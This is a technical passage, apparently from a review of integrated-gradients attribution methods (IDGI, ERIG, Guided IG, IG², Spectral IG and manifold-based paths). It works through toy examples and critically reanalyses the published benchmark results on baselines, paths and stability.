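Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, share each increment in proportion to the squared gradient. IDGI stands for Important Direction Gradient Integration, and is unrelated to the similarly named Integrated Decision Gradients. At each step, a feature receives

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,\delta f_k.$$

The gradient points in the direction that increases the output fastest. Any step along the path has a part parallel to the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. To a first approximation, the perpendicular part leaves the output unchanged, so Yang and colleagues call it the noise direction and discard it.

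At the input end of the running example, the gradient is (1, 2) and the path moves in the direction (2, 1). The part of this movement parallel to the gradient is (0.8, 1.6), and the perpendicular part is (1.2, −0.6). Multiplying each part by the gradient, feature by feature, gives (0.8, 3.2) and (1.2, −1.2), which add up to IG's (2, 2). The perpendicular contributions sum to zero across features, but each has a magnitude of 1.2. They also contain the information that $x_1$ moved twice as far as $x_2$. Whether that is noise depends on whether you want the scores to reflect how far each feature moved.

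"Noise" is sometimes the right word. For example, a model might compute $x_3$ plus a tiny, rapid ripple, $0.01\sin(10{,}000\,(x_1 - x_2))$. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01. Along the straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) it is always zero, yet its gradient there is (100, −100, 0). IG returns scores of (100, −100, 1) for an output that rose by 1. IDGI returns about (0.5, 0.5, 0). Squaring the gradient makes the noise in the scores much smaller, but IDGI still credits the ripple and gives almost nothing to $x_3$, the feature responsible for the rise.

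The drawbacks appear even in a linear model. For $3x_1 - x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG gives (3, −1). IDGI gives (1.8, 0.2), so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. The example also shows how IDGI fails the linearity axiom, because applying it to $3x_1$ and $-x_2$ separately gives 3 and −1 rather than 1.8 and 0.2. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this failure but consider it unimportant for deep networks. They also note that sensitivity(a) is guaranteed only if the output rises or falls steadily along the path.

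But unlike IG, IDGI can give a nonzero score to a pixel that equals the baseline. In the earlier example of a bright stroke next to a dark gap, $x_1(1 - x_2)$, IG scored the gap zero, while IDGI gives the gap about 0.21 and the stroke 0.79. The gap's positive score is again misleading, since brightening the gap would lower the output.

### Two changes in one comparison

Moving from IG to IDGI squares the gradient and drops the displacement. With two choices for each factor, the running example has four combinations:

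| | Gradient | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| With displacement | (1, 1), IG | (0.67, 1.33) |
| Without displacement | (0.67, 1.33) | (0.4, 1.6), IDGI |

Each change alone shifts a third of a point from $x_1$ to $x_2$, and both together shift 0.6. The published comparisons cover only the two named methods, one with neither change and one with both, so they can't show which change produced an improvement. Their results also include the side effect on flat steps, and emphasising the steep part of the path improves rankings by itself, as the Split IG results show.

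IDGI raised IG's insertion score by a large margin, between 0.08 and 0.15, on all 11 ImageNet classifiers that Yang and colleagues tested. They used 200 steps, a black baseline and only the images that each model classified correctly, between 33,000 and 39,000 per model. On Inception v3, the score rose from 0.348 to 0.478. The plain gradient at the input scored 0.214 on that model and came last on all 11.

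The insertion test began with a black image, so inserting a black pixel changed nothing. IDGI could rank black pixels highly, which IG never does, but it still scored better than IG. This suggests that ranking pixels well doesn't require the displacement.

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated much of the experiment on ten of the models with their own evaluation code. With 128 steps, IDGI again raised IG's insertion score on all ten, but the absolute scores were quite different. On Inception v3, IG scored 0.135 and IDGI 0.419, a gap more than twice as large as in the original. The two experiments used different software libraries and versions of the networks, which may explain some of the difference.

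Singhi and Kumari found exceptions when they applied IDGI to BlurIG, a method whose path runs from a blurred image to the sharp one. IDGI slightly lowered BlurIG's insertion score on MobileNetV2, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They suggest that the residual (skip) connections in all three networks might interfere. An inconsistency in the BlurIG runs could also explain the exceptions. In the repeat, BlurIG's scores without IDGI differ widely between similar networks (0.430 on ResNet-101 but 0.140 on ResNet-152, and 0.039 on VGG-16 but 0.256 on VGG-19), although the original scores for these pairs were nearly equal. IDGI made little difference precisely where BlurIG's score was unusually high.

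IDGI also needs more steps than IG. Going from 8 to 128 steps on Inception v3 raised IDGI's insertion score by 0.224 and IG's by 0.024. Singhi and Kumari trace this to IDGI's linear approximation, which treats the gradient as constant over each step. With 8 steps, a single step may contain most of the rise in output, and that rise is then divided among the input features according to one noisy gradient. The total is still correct, so the user can't detect the problem from the scores.

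### A dial for the gradient

The newest of these methods, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), has a setting that controls how strongly the gradient influences the weights. Like IDGI, it uses squared gradients and leaves out the displacement. It squares the gradients because a small random disturbance to feature $i$ causes variance in the output proportional to $g_i^2$.

At each point on the path, ERIG looks for the most even weights possible, measured by their entropy $-\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$, subject to the condition that the weighted average of the squared gradients stays above some threshold. The solution is

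$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

In theory the threshold determines the temperature $\tau$. In practice the analyst sets $\tau$ directly and keeps it constant along the path. A low temperature gives nearly all of each increment to the feature with the largest gradient. As the temperature rises, the shares become more equal. In the running example:

| Temperature | Scores |
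|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.05, 1.95) |
| 1 | (0.43, 1.57) |
| 3 | (0.76, 1.24) |
| 10 | (0.93, 1.07) |
| Infinite | (1, 1) |

Raising $\tau$ therefore removes the gradient gradually, and a temperature sweep is the closest thing in this literature to a dose-response experiment on the gradient. In the limit, each of the $N$ features gets

$$\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{N}.$$

These scores are complete and still depend on the model through its output at the two endpoints, but they contain no information about which features matter. They also violate sensitivity(b), as does ERIG at any finite temperature, because a feature with zero gradient still gets a positive weight.

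The same temperature can have different effects on different models. Doubling a model's output quadruples its squared gradients, so $\tau = 3$ then acts as $\tau = 0.75$ did before. Rescaling the pixels has a similar effect. IDGI does not have this problem because a common factor in the gradients cancels out of its weights.

The paper varies the temperature from 0.001 to 1,000 on ResNet-101 and two image transformers, ViT-Base and EVA-02. The ranking and localisation measures peak at intermediate temperatures, and the paper uses 3 as the default. When the input is perturbed, the maps change much more at temperatures below 3. This instability drops sharply above 3 and then levels off. The measured noise in the maps keeps falling as the temperature rises.

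The paper's main theorem predicts the levelling-off. A perturbation of the input changes an ERIG score in two ways:

$$\Delta A_i \approx \int_0^1 \Big( w_i\,\Delta\dot{f} + \Delta w_i\,\dot{f} \Big)\,dt,$$

where $\dot f$ is the rate at which the output changes along the path. The first term arises because the output follows a different course, and the second because the features share it differently. The size of the second term is at most about

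$$\frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\,\lVert\eta\rVert}{2\tau},$$

where $L_f$ is the largest possible gradient, $L_g$ is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change, and $\eta$ is the perturbation. The bound on the first term does not contain $\tau$. As the temperature rises, the second term vanishes and only the instability of the output itself remains.

So the plateau is stable because the map gives every feature an equal share. According to the paper's description of the sweep, the instability has already dropped by the time the temperature passes 3, so much of ERIG's stability at the default setting may also come from a map that doesn't distinguish between features.

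A variant in the appendix changes the temperature along the path, from $10^{10}$ at the baseline to $10^{-10}$ at the input. Features share the early increments equally, while the feature with the strongest gradient gets nearly all of each late one. This raised the deletion score, where lower is better, by 0.20 to 0.35 on every network, though on ResNet-101 the insertion score improved from 0.489 to 0.535. The schedule does not depend on where the output rises, so for classifiers that saturate early, it uses the gradient mainly after most of the rise has already been shared out. The paper rejects this variant in favour of a constant temperature.

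### Do the rankings improve?

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* compares ERIG with five other methods on six ImageNet networks, using three tests that depend only on the ranking of the pixels. Two are versions of insertion and deletion. The third, the accuracy information curve (AIC), adds the top-ranked pixels back to a blurred image and plots the classifier's accuracy against how much of the image's information is restored.

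Across the 18 combinations of network and test, ERIG leads the best competing method by an average of 0.44%. This is a demanding comparison because the best competitor varies between combinations, but the lead comes from a single result, ERIG's insertion score on MobileNetV4, which is 16% above the next best. Without it, ERIG trails by about 0.4% on average over the other 17. ERIG also trails by 0.40% on a second dataset, Oxford-IIIT Pet (photos of cats and dogs).

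No single treatment of the gradient wins everywhere. These are the results for ResNet-101:

| | Insertion (higher is better) | AIC (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.395 | 0.684 | 0.388 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.321 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.661 | 0.327 |

On this network, IG has the best AIC of all the methods, and IDGI has the best insertion and deletion scores. On the other five networks, IDGI beats IG on all three tests. Yang and colleagues also found a better AIC for IDGI on all their networks, including a version of ResNet-101, so IG's better AIC here may be specific to this network or sample of images.

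It is less obvious why ERIG and IDGI do about equally well when their weights can look so different. When $\tau$ is large compared with the squared gradients, the softmax is approximately

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\overline{g^2}$ is the average squared gradient over the features. Every feature gets nearly the same score, with a small correction that depends on its squared gradient. The ranking depends entirely on that correction. A map can thus be almost flat and still rank the pixels much as IDGI does. A ranking test can't tell how small the differences are, because it replaces the scores with their order.

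The paper's noise figures suggest that something like this happens on ResNet-101. Its noise measure estimates how much the scores fluctuate between neighbouring pixels, and for ERIG this corresponds to a standard deviation of about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If the output rises by about 1 and the rise is divided equally among 50,176 pixels, each pixel's share is $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is thousands of times larger. The measure is insensitive to smooth variation, so the maps could still contain broad structure. The paper also plots the weights along the path and reports that they become as concentrated as IDGI's where the output changes quickly, which is evidence against what the noise figures suggest. Publishing the raw range of the scores would settle the question.

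### How much of the stability is real?

The abstract claims that ERIG improves stability about 47-fold on average over the next-best method, and by up to four orders of magnitude over IG. These figures depend heavily on the scale of the scores. A method can improve its max-sensitivity simply by producing smaller numbers. Relative input stability divides the relative change in the map by the relative change in the input, which removes the scale. On ResNet-101, where lower is better for both:

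| | Max-sensitivity | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| BlurIG | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

ERIG is about 116 times better than the next-best method by max-sensitivity and about 12 times better by the relative measure. Compared with IG, it is about 8,000 times better by max-sensitivity but about 28 times better by the relative measure, so most of its max-sensitivity advantage over IG comes from smaller scores. The same is true of IDGI, which is 69 times better than IG by max-sensitivity but only 1.6 times better by the relative measure.

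Singhi and Kumari also found IDGI far more stable than IG when they compressed images as JPEG files and measured the mean squared difference between the maps. That measure has the same weakness, because IG's scores can include large positive and negative values that cancel in the total, while the absolute scores IDGI assigns in a step never add up to more than the change in output.

A map can score as low as ERIG on max-sensitivity without identifying the important pixels. For example, a map could give each of the $N$ input values an equal share of the output. If a perturbation changes the output by $c$, each share changes by $c/N$, and the whole map moves by $c/\sqrt{N}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{N}$ is about 388, so an output change of 0.033 would give a max-sensitivity of 0.000085, almost exactly ERIG's score. The paper does not report how much the outputs changed,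 so the match could be accidental.

A twelvefold gain on the relative measure is still considerable, though equal shares would also do well on it, since their relative change equals the relative change in the total. The gain also isn't universal. With a ViT-B network on the pet photos, ERIG has the best max-sensitivity of the six methods (0.0064) but the worst relative input stability (26.0, compared with 9.9 for BlurIG).

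The paper also reports that ERIG's maps overlap much better with outlines of the objects. On ResNet-101, its average intersection over union is 0.162, compared with 0.078 for IG and 0.021 for IDGI. To calculate this measure, the paper uses a threshold to turn each map into a mask, then divides the area that the mask and the object share by the total area they cover. It averages the results over 19 fixed thresholds, which lowers the scores of spiky maps because few of their pixels pass. IDGI scores very poorly on this measure, but it localised objects better than IG when Yang and colleagues chose the best threshold for each map.

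IDGI's masks are nearly empty in this test, so their pixel accuracy of 63% is roughly the share of the images that is background, and objects must cover the other 37%. A mask that marked the entire image as object would get an overlap score of about 0.37, more than twice ERIG's, so a higher score here can simply mean a larger mask.

### Sign and size

An appendix to the ERIG paper tests a version that restores the gradient's sign by multiplying each weight by +1 or −1, according to the sign of that feature's gradient at that step. On ResNet-101, the insertion score falls from 0.489 to 0.311 and the deletion score rises from 0.327 to 0.700. Overlap with the objects rises from 0.162 to 0.251, but pixel accuracy drops from 66% to 52%, as one would expect from larger masks.

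According to the paper, the unsigned map adds up how strongly the output responds to a feature in either direction, while the signed map keeps only responses with a consistent direction. The gradients of background pixels keep changing sign, so they cancel out in the signed map. Removing these pixels can still change the output, so the signed map scores worse than the unsigned map on deletion tests.

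The experiment does not isolate the effect of the sign, though. The signed weights no longer sum to 1, so the scores lose completeness. Where the output falls, the negative increment flips the sign of every contribution, so a feature that was pushing the output up gets a negative amount, whereas IG would give it a positive one if its displacement is positive. And if ERIG's weights are nearly equal, multiplying them by +1 or −1 leaves scores that reflect almost nothing except the signs. In that case the experiment comes close to replacing the gradient with its sign, and the poor results suggest that the gradient's size contributes more to the ranking than its direction does.

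Researchers have long disagreed about how to handle negative gradients. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* sorts earlier methods into three groups. Some discard negative gradients because they treat them as evidence for other classes, some decide whether to keep them based on the dataset, and some treat the gradient's magnitude as more informative than its direction. The paper takes the third view, and its method averages absolute gradients over noisy copies of the image and gives less weight to pixels whose gradients vary little between copies. The method outperforms seven other gradient-based methods on photos of objects, skin lesions and places, but the noise and the variance weighting could explain this as much as the absolute values do.

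To test directly whether the gradient carries class information, one can explain a different class and check whether the map changes in the right way. FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds assembled from known parts, makes this possible. The test picks two wrong classes that each share two distinct parts with the pictured bird. Explaining the first class should put more importance on the parts it shares with the bird than explaining the second class does, and vice versa. An equal-share map would score exactly 0.5, because the class with the larger total would come out higher in both comparisons, and only one of those results would be correct. On ResNet-50, IG scores 0.980, IDGI 0.958 and ERIG 0.985.

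This is the best evidence that ERIG at its default temperature can keep useful information from the gradient, at least on these networks. It also shows that squaring the gradient and dropping the displacement reduce class sensitivity only slightly. A harder test on the same birds removes one part at a time and correlates the resulting drops in the class score with the importance of the parts. On ResNet-50, the published scores correspond to average rank correlations of about 0.18 for IG, 0.23 for IDGI and 0.22 for ERIG. All three methods distinguish the classes well but are much less reliable at measuring how much each part matters.

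None of the papers on IG, IDGI and ERIG replaces the gradients along the path with those of a second trained model, or with constants in each method's own formula. Such experiments may exist elsewhere. A second model with the same accuracy would be especially informative because it would show how much of a map is specific to one network and how much any good classifier would produce.

### Gradients that don't affect the prediction

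Even an exact gradient can contain information that is irrelevant to the classifier's decision. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

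But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $h$, which can be anything. Suppose a two-class model has logits $x_1$ and 0. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), IG on the first logit gives (1, 0). If we add $10x_2$ to both logits, the model's predicted probabilities stay the same for every input, but IG now gives (1, 10). IDGI gives about (0.11, 10.89) because it squares the gradient components, which gives more weight to the larger one.

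This doesn't contradict implementation invariance, because the two models compute different logits. But a user who wants to know why the classifier prefers one class probably regards them as the same model, and an explanation of one logit can mostly reflect something that doesn't affect the choice.

Explaining the difference between two logits removes the problem, since $h$ cancels. Explaining a probability also removes it, but brings back the vanishing gradients of confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret add that gradients of the training loss, which depend on the probabilities, aren't entirely safe either, because two models can have nearly equal losses everywhere and very different gradients, as in the ripple example.

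Training with the usual classification loss doesn't determine $h$, so it is puzzling that the logit gradients of ordinary networks look as meaningful as they do. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret propose reading a logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density, so that $e^{f_i(x)}$ measures how typical the image $x$ is of class $i$. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class. If the network happens to have learned a reasonable model of what each class looks like, its gradients will highlight the object, whether or not those pixels distinguish the class from the others.

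They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, by training networks to bring this implicit density closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, while training that pushed the density away from the real distribution had the opposite effect. One of the networks with improved gradients was only 72.2% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the ordinary network. A clearer gradient map therefore isn't a sign of a better classifier, and may reflect what the class looks like more than how the network makes its decision.

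The same ambiguity affects deletion tests. A test that tracks the logit measures how typical the damaged image is of the class, and adding $h$ can change the result arbitrarily. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy instead. Logits are not always the worse choice in practice, though. IG did better on logits than on probabilities in the backdoor benchmark, where nobody had added a misleading function to the logits.

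## Which matters more, the baseline or the shape of the path?

For a linear model, only the baseline matters. The gradient is the same everywhere, so feature $i$ gets the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ on any path. The shape of the path also makes no difference for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, because each score is then the change in that feature's own effect between baseline and input.

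The shape of the path starts to matter when features interact, so that the effect of one depends on the value of another. Take a model with two features and two paths that share their endpoints and enclose a region $R$. By Green's theorem, the two paths' scores for $x_1$ differ by

$$\left|\iint_R \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\,dx_1\,dx_2\right|,$$

and their scores for $x_2$ differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the running example, $f = x_1x_2$ with input (2, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the second derivative is 1 everywhere. The straight line and the path that moves $x_1$ first enclose a triangle of area 1, and they give $x_1$ scores of 1 and 0.

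Pixels interact strongly in image classifiers, so both the baseline and the shape of the path can matter. Comparing their effects requires running several paths from each of several baselines. Three of the papers that propose new paths include small experiments of this kind.

### What each baseline takes absence to mean

A baseline is supposed to represent an input without the information that the model uses, but few models have a natural input of that kind. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is not a neutral baseline. With that baseline, a patient's blood sugar of zero would also get a score of zero, just as black pixels do with a black baseline.

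Each common baseline for images comes with its own idea of absence:

| Baseline | What absence means | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black | No light anywhere | Black pixels score zero |
| Mean | Every pixel has the average colour | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Maximum distance | Every pixel is as far as possible from its real value | The baseline still contains much of the image |
| Blurred copy | Fine detail is missing | Favours pixels that differ from their neighbours |
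| Random noise | Pixel values are unknown and unrelated to each other | Some pixels match the noise by chance |
| Training images | Pixel values are unknown but follow the data | Needs many baselines |
| Counterfactual | The evidence for this class over another is missing | Depends on the other class |

As the experiment with shifted inputs showed, an all-zero image isn't always black. Many pipelines subtract the average colour first, which makes zero a shade of grey.

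For training images, analysts usually average IG over many baselines, a method known as expected gradients or Expected IG. Each sample consists of one random training image $x'$ and one random position $\alpha$ on the straight line from it to the input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\;\alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Averaging reduces the blind spot, since few pixels match every baseline. However, the sum converges more slowly than in ordinary IG, and the analyst still has to choose the distribution $D$.

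A counterfactual baseline makes the attribution explain why the model chose one class rather than another. When Zhuo and Ge explained handwritten 5s against 3s, 6s and 9s, a different part of the digit stood out each time. They also compared reference classes on ImageNet photos using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random pixel inside the area a person marked scores higher than a random pixel outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For photos with a distracting second object, references from classes to which the network assigned high probability gave an AUC of 0.905, compared with 0.864 for references from other classes. For objects on a plain background, references from other classes scored higher (0.781 against 0.755).

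### How three methods build their paths

Guided IG starts at the baseline and computes the model's gradient there. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, it picks the 10% with the smallest absolute partial derivatives and moves only those towards the input. It multiplies each pixel's gradient by its movement, adds the product to the pixel's score, and repeats this until the image is complete. The idea is to move each pixel while the output is insensitive to it. Kapishnikov and colleagues would ideally minimise

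$$\sum_i \int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha,$$

but this would require knowing the model's output everywhere, so they use the step-by-step rule as an approximation.

In the running example, both derivatives are zero at the baseline, so both features start to move. After a tiny step to $(2\varepsilon, \varepsilon)$, the gradient is $(\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon)$. Now $x_1$ has the smaller derivative, so it moves all the way to 2 before $x_2$ continues. Guided IG's scores approach (0, 2), compared with IG's (1, 1). This result comes from Guided IG's step-by-step rule, not from the quantity it is meant to minimise. Any path that only raises the two features makes positive contributions that add up to 2, so the straight line does equally well on that quantity.

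A guided path can deviate far from the straight line. To limit this, Kapishnikov and colleagues describe an option that makes the path pass through anchor points on the line and runs Guided IG separately between them. More anchors bring the result closer to IG.

IG² builds its path and baseline together by changing the input step by step until the network represents it more like a reference image from another class. At each step, it computes how each pixel affects the distance between the two images' activations in the next-to-last layer, rescales that gradient to a fixed length, and moves the image to reduce the distance. In their experiments, Zhuo and Ge average the resulting maps over several references.

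The toy example for IG² is $f = \max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ with input (3, 3) and reference (0, 0). IG from (0, 0) gives (3, 0), because $x_1$ exceeds $x_2 - 1$ along the whole line. IG² first lowers $x_1$ to 2, where the two terms are equal, and then lowers the features in turn until it reaches (0, 1). Integrating back along this path with very small steps gives about (2, 1). The example changes both the baseline and the path, but a straight line from (0, 1) still gives (3, 0), so the path accounts for the whole difference in scores here.

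Spectral IG orders the displacement by structure. For each colour channel, it lays out the displacement as a grid of pixels and applies singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the grid as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ measures its strength. In photos, the strongest patterns tend to be large shapes and the weakest fine texture. Pattern $i$ starts to appear at

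$$s_i = (1 - \omega)\left(1 - \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_1}\right)$$

and is complete at $s_i + \omega$. With the default $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern fades in over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as strong between 0.3 and 0.7, and the weakest patterns over the last 40%. With $\omega = 1$, all patterns fade in together and the path is IG's straight line.

The spectral path depends on the baseline because it comes from an SVD of the displacement from the baseline to the input, so a new baseline changes which structures the path adds first. The path doesn't depend on the model, and it adds only about 16% to IG's running time.

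### The wafer-map grid

A wafer map is an image showing which chips on a silicon wafer failed. Zhuo and Ge trained a classifier that recognises types of defect pattern with more than 98.5% accuracy. They compared the attribution maps with outlines of the defects based on expert knowledge, and also ran addition and deletion tests, which resemble the insertion and deletion tests.

| Path | Baseline | AUC (higher is better) | Addition (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
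|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Black | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.061 |
| Straight | Training images | 0.810 | 0.777 | 0.053 |
| Straight | Counterfactual | 0.845 | 0.842 | 0.041 |
| Guided IG | Black | 0.758 | 0.789 | 0.050 |
| Guided IG | Training images | 0.804 | 0.775 | 0.043 |
| Guided IG | Counterfactual | 0.781 | 0.819 | 0.037 |
| IG² | Counterfactual | 0.849 | 0.898 | 0.036 |

The baseline affects AUC more than the shape of the path does. Replacing the black baseline with the counterfactual one raises the straight path's AUC by 0.113. Switching from the straight path to Guided IG's path raises AUC by 0.026 with the black baseline and lowers it by 0.064 with the counterfactual one. IG²'s path adds 0.004.

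In the addition test, by contrast, the path matters more. On the straight path, the counterfactual baseline adds 0.013, and IG²'s path then adds another 0.056. In the deletion test, the baseline again accounts for most of the improvement, 0.020 out of 0.025.

The baseline may matter more for AUC because of how the counterfactual is made. The search changes a defective wafer until the network represents it much like a normal one, so the displacement should be large where the defect is and can outline much of it even without the output's gradient. Zhuo and Ge's maps of this displacement alone highlighted the relevant regions, along with many irrelevant pixels. AUC compares the map with the experts' outline, so this kind of baseline raises it even if the rest of the formula contributes little.

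In the paper's main comparison on the same dataset, Expected IG, a simpler method that uses straight paths from normal wafers, did about as well as IG² on AUC, with 0.850, and had an addition score of 0.883. The grid's figures for a straight path from training images are lower, at 0.810 and 0.777, although the two setups seem similar. The setups may differ in how many baselines they average or which images they use as baselines. If the higher figures are the fairer comparison, IG² has no advantage over a straight path in AUC, and its advantage in the addition test shrinks to 0.015.

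IG²'s path always ends at the baseline its own search finds, so it can't be tested with a black image as the baseline, and the grid can't be completed.

### The ImageNet grid

Kim and colleagues tested all nine combinations of three baselines and three paths on 500 ImageNet images, with ResNet-18 as the classifier. The scores are DiffID (insertion minus deletion):

| Path | Zero baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline |
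|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

From the zero baseline, the spectral path outperforms the straight path by 0.189. From the blurred baseline, it does so by 0.010, and Guided IG does worse than the straight path. The best path also depends on the baseline, since Guided IG performs best from the mean-image baseline.

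The effect of each factor depends on the other. Changing only the baseline to the blurred one raises the score by 0.147, and changing only the path to the spectral one raises it by 0.189. The two changes apparently fix much the same problem, since making both gives a score of 0.314, which is lower than with the spectral path alone and below the 0.49 or so expected if the gains were independent.

A plausible explanation is that a straight line from a blurred copy starts with the large shapes and gradually adds detail, as the spectral path does from a black image. Subtracting the blurred copy also leaves a displacement that is mostly detail, so the spectral path has little coarse structure to add first.

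Kim and colleagues conclude that the spectral path is robust to the choice of baseline, because its scores vary by only 0.032, compared with 0.147 for IG. This helps users who don't know which baseline to choose. But across the grid, the best spectral score is only 0.042 above the best IG score, less than a quarter of the lead that a comparison from the zero baseline alone would show. Part of a new path's reported gain may therefore only compensate for a poor baseline.

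Some of the gain comes from the path itself. Kim and colleagues replaced SVD with other ways of adding coarse structure before fine detail. Averaged over three datasets and three classifiers, SVD scored 0.405, a Laplacian pyramid 0.351, wavelets 0.335 and a cosine transform 0.273. IG, which follows a straight line, averages about 0.288 in the same nine settings. The cosine transform scores below the straight line, so going from coarse to fine is not enough by itself to beat it.

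Raising the overlap setting $\omega$ changes the path smoothly, but the score can change abruptly. On ImageNet with ResNet-18, the score stays between 0.315 and 0.343 for $\omega$ from 0.1 to 0.5, then drops to 0.230 at 0.6. Kim and colleagues attribute drops like this to the path becoming too similar to IG's. That is consistent with a lower score, but it doesn't explain why the drop is so sudden.

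### A third grid and its complications

Kapishnikov and colleagues also varied the baseline when they tested Guided IG. The table shows how much the guided path changes IG's AUC from the same baseline:

| Images | Black | Average of black and white | Average of two random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +0.057 | +0.071 | +0.033 |
| Open Images | +0.073 | +0.053 | +0.007 |
| Retinal photos | −0.214 | −0.280 | −0.281 |
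| Retinal photos, 20 anchors | +0.030 | +0.026 | +0.001 |

On Open Images, a collection of everyday photos, the gain nearly vanishes as the baseline improves. IG's score rises from 0.557 with a black baseline to 0.600 with two random ones. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet, where the largest gain is in the middle column.

The results are different for the retinal photos, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. IG's score falls from 0.833 to 0.791 with random baselines, but the gain from the anchored path still disappears, so a poor baseline doesn't guarantee that a new path will help. The sample is small (165 images), but the guided path makes the scores much worse without the anchors.

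The last two columns also average two maps, which can reduce noise whatever the baselines are. The experiment would need a column that averages two maps from similar baselines to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the baselines.

### How far to trust the grids

All three grids come from papers that introduce one of the paths being tested, and a method can do much worse when other researchers test it. IG² clearly outperformed IG on every dataset in its own paper's main comparison. When Kim and colleagues ran both with ResNet-18, IG² scored slightly higher than IG on ImageNet (0.182 against 0.159) but far lower on photos of flowers (0.019 against 0.177). Their settings might explain this, because they used a random reference, whereas Zhuo and Ge recommend averaging over references from many classes.

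The scores also depend on what the test replaces removed pixels with. In an experiment on 1,000 images, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that the blurred baseline did especially well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Kim and colleagues do not specify the replacement for DiffID. If it was a blur, the test may have favoured the blurred baseline, and the spectral path's true lead over the best straight path would then be larger than 0.042.

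Their grid also has no margins of error, so the 0.010 difference between the spectral and straight paths with the blurred baseline could easily be due to chance. The wafer-map grid has none either. The 0.189 difference with the zero baseline is much less likely to be due to chance, and the lead was nearly the same in the main comparison on that network.

### Paths from generative models

Other methods are designed to keep every image on the path realistic. A half-faded photo is unlike anything in the training data, so the network's gradients there may be meaningless. These methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data, to choose the images between the baseline and the input. Realistic images occupy a small, curved region, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images.

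Enhanced IG and Manifold IG both use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Enhanced IG's path is a straight line between the codes of the baseline and the input, while Manifold IG's is a curve fitted to the geometry of the latent space. Kim and colleagues ran both methods from the same black baseline as IG, in nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and found no general improvement. Enhanced IG had a higher DiffID than IG in three combinations and Manifold IG did in two, and the largest gain was about 0.010.

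The group that developed Spectral IG has also combined latent codes with Guided IG in a method called MA-GIG (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026, *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*). At each step, MA-GIG decodes the current code into an image, computes how each number in the code affects the classifier's output, and moves only the numbers with the smallest effects towards the input's code. Changing one number changes many pixels in a coordinated way, whereas Guided IG changes pixels independently.

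Kim and colleagues use this difference to argue that Guided IG leaves the data manifold. Their proof covers a small step that starts from a realistic image and points mostly away from the manifold. A guided path usually starts from a black image, which is hardly realistic, so the proof describes only what could go wrong later on the path.

MA-GIG's decoder does not reproduce the baseline or the input exactly, so the method replaces the first and last decoded images with the real ones. The last step therefore adds whatever detail the decoder missed, plus any remaining difference between the codes, and the method multiplies this whole change by the gradient at a single image. With a poor decoder, much of the displacement could enter the scores in that step.

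MA-GIG accepts any baseline, so it can be run from the same one as IG and Guided IG. Kim and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier path-based methods on several datasets and classifiers. But a comparison from one baseline only shows how the paths perform from that baseline. The spectral path's lead from a black image, for example, almost disappears from a blurred one.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, take the path from a flow that turns a reference distribution, such as random noise, into the distribution of real images. They look for the flow that does this with the lowest kinetic action, which is the average squared speed of the moving images, added up over time. They train a network called Rectified Flow to approximate this flow. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards to find the reference image that leads to it, then run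 it forwards and multiply the classifier's gradients by the changes in the image between steps.

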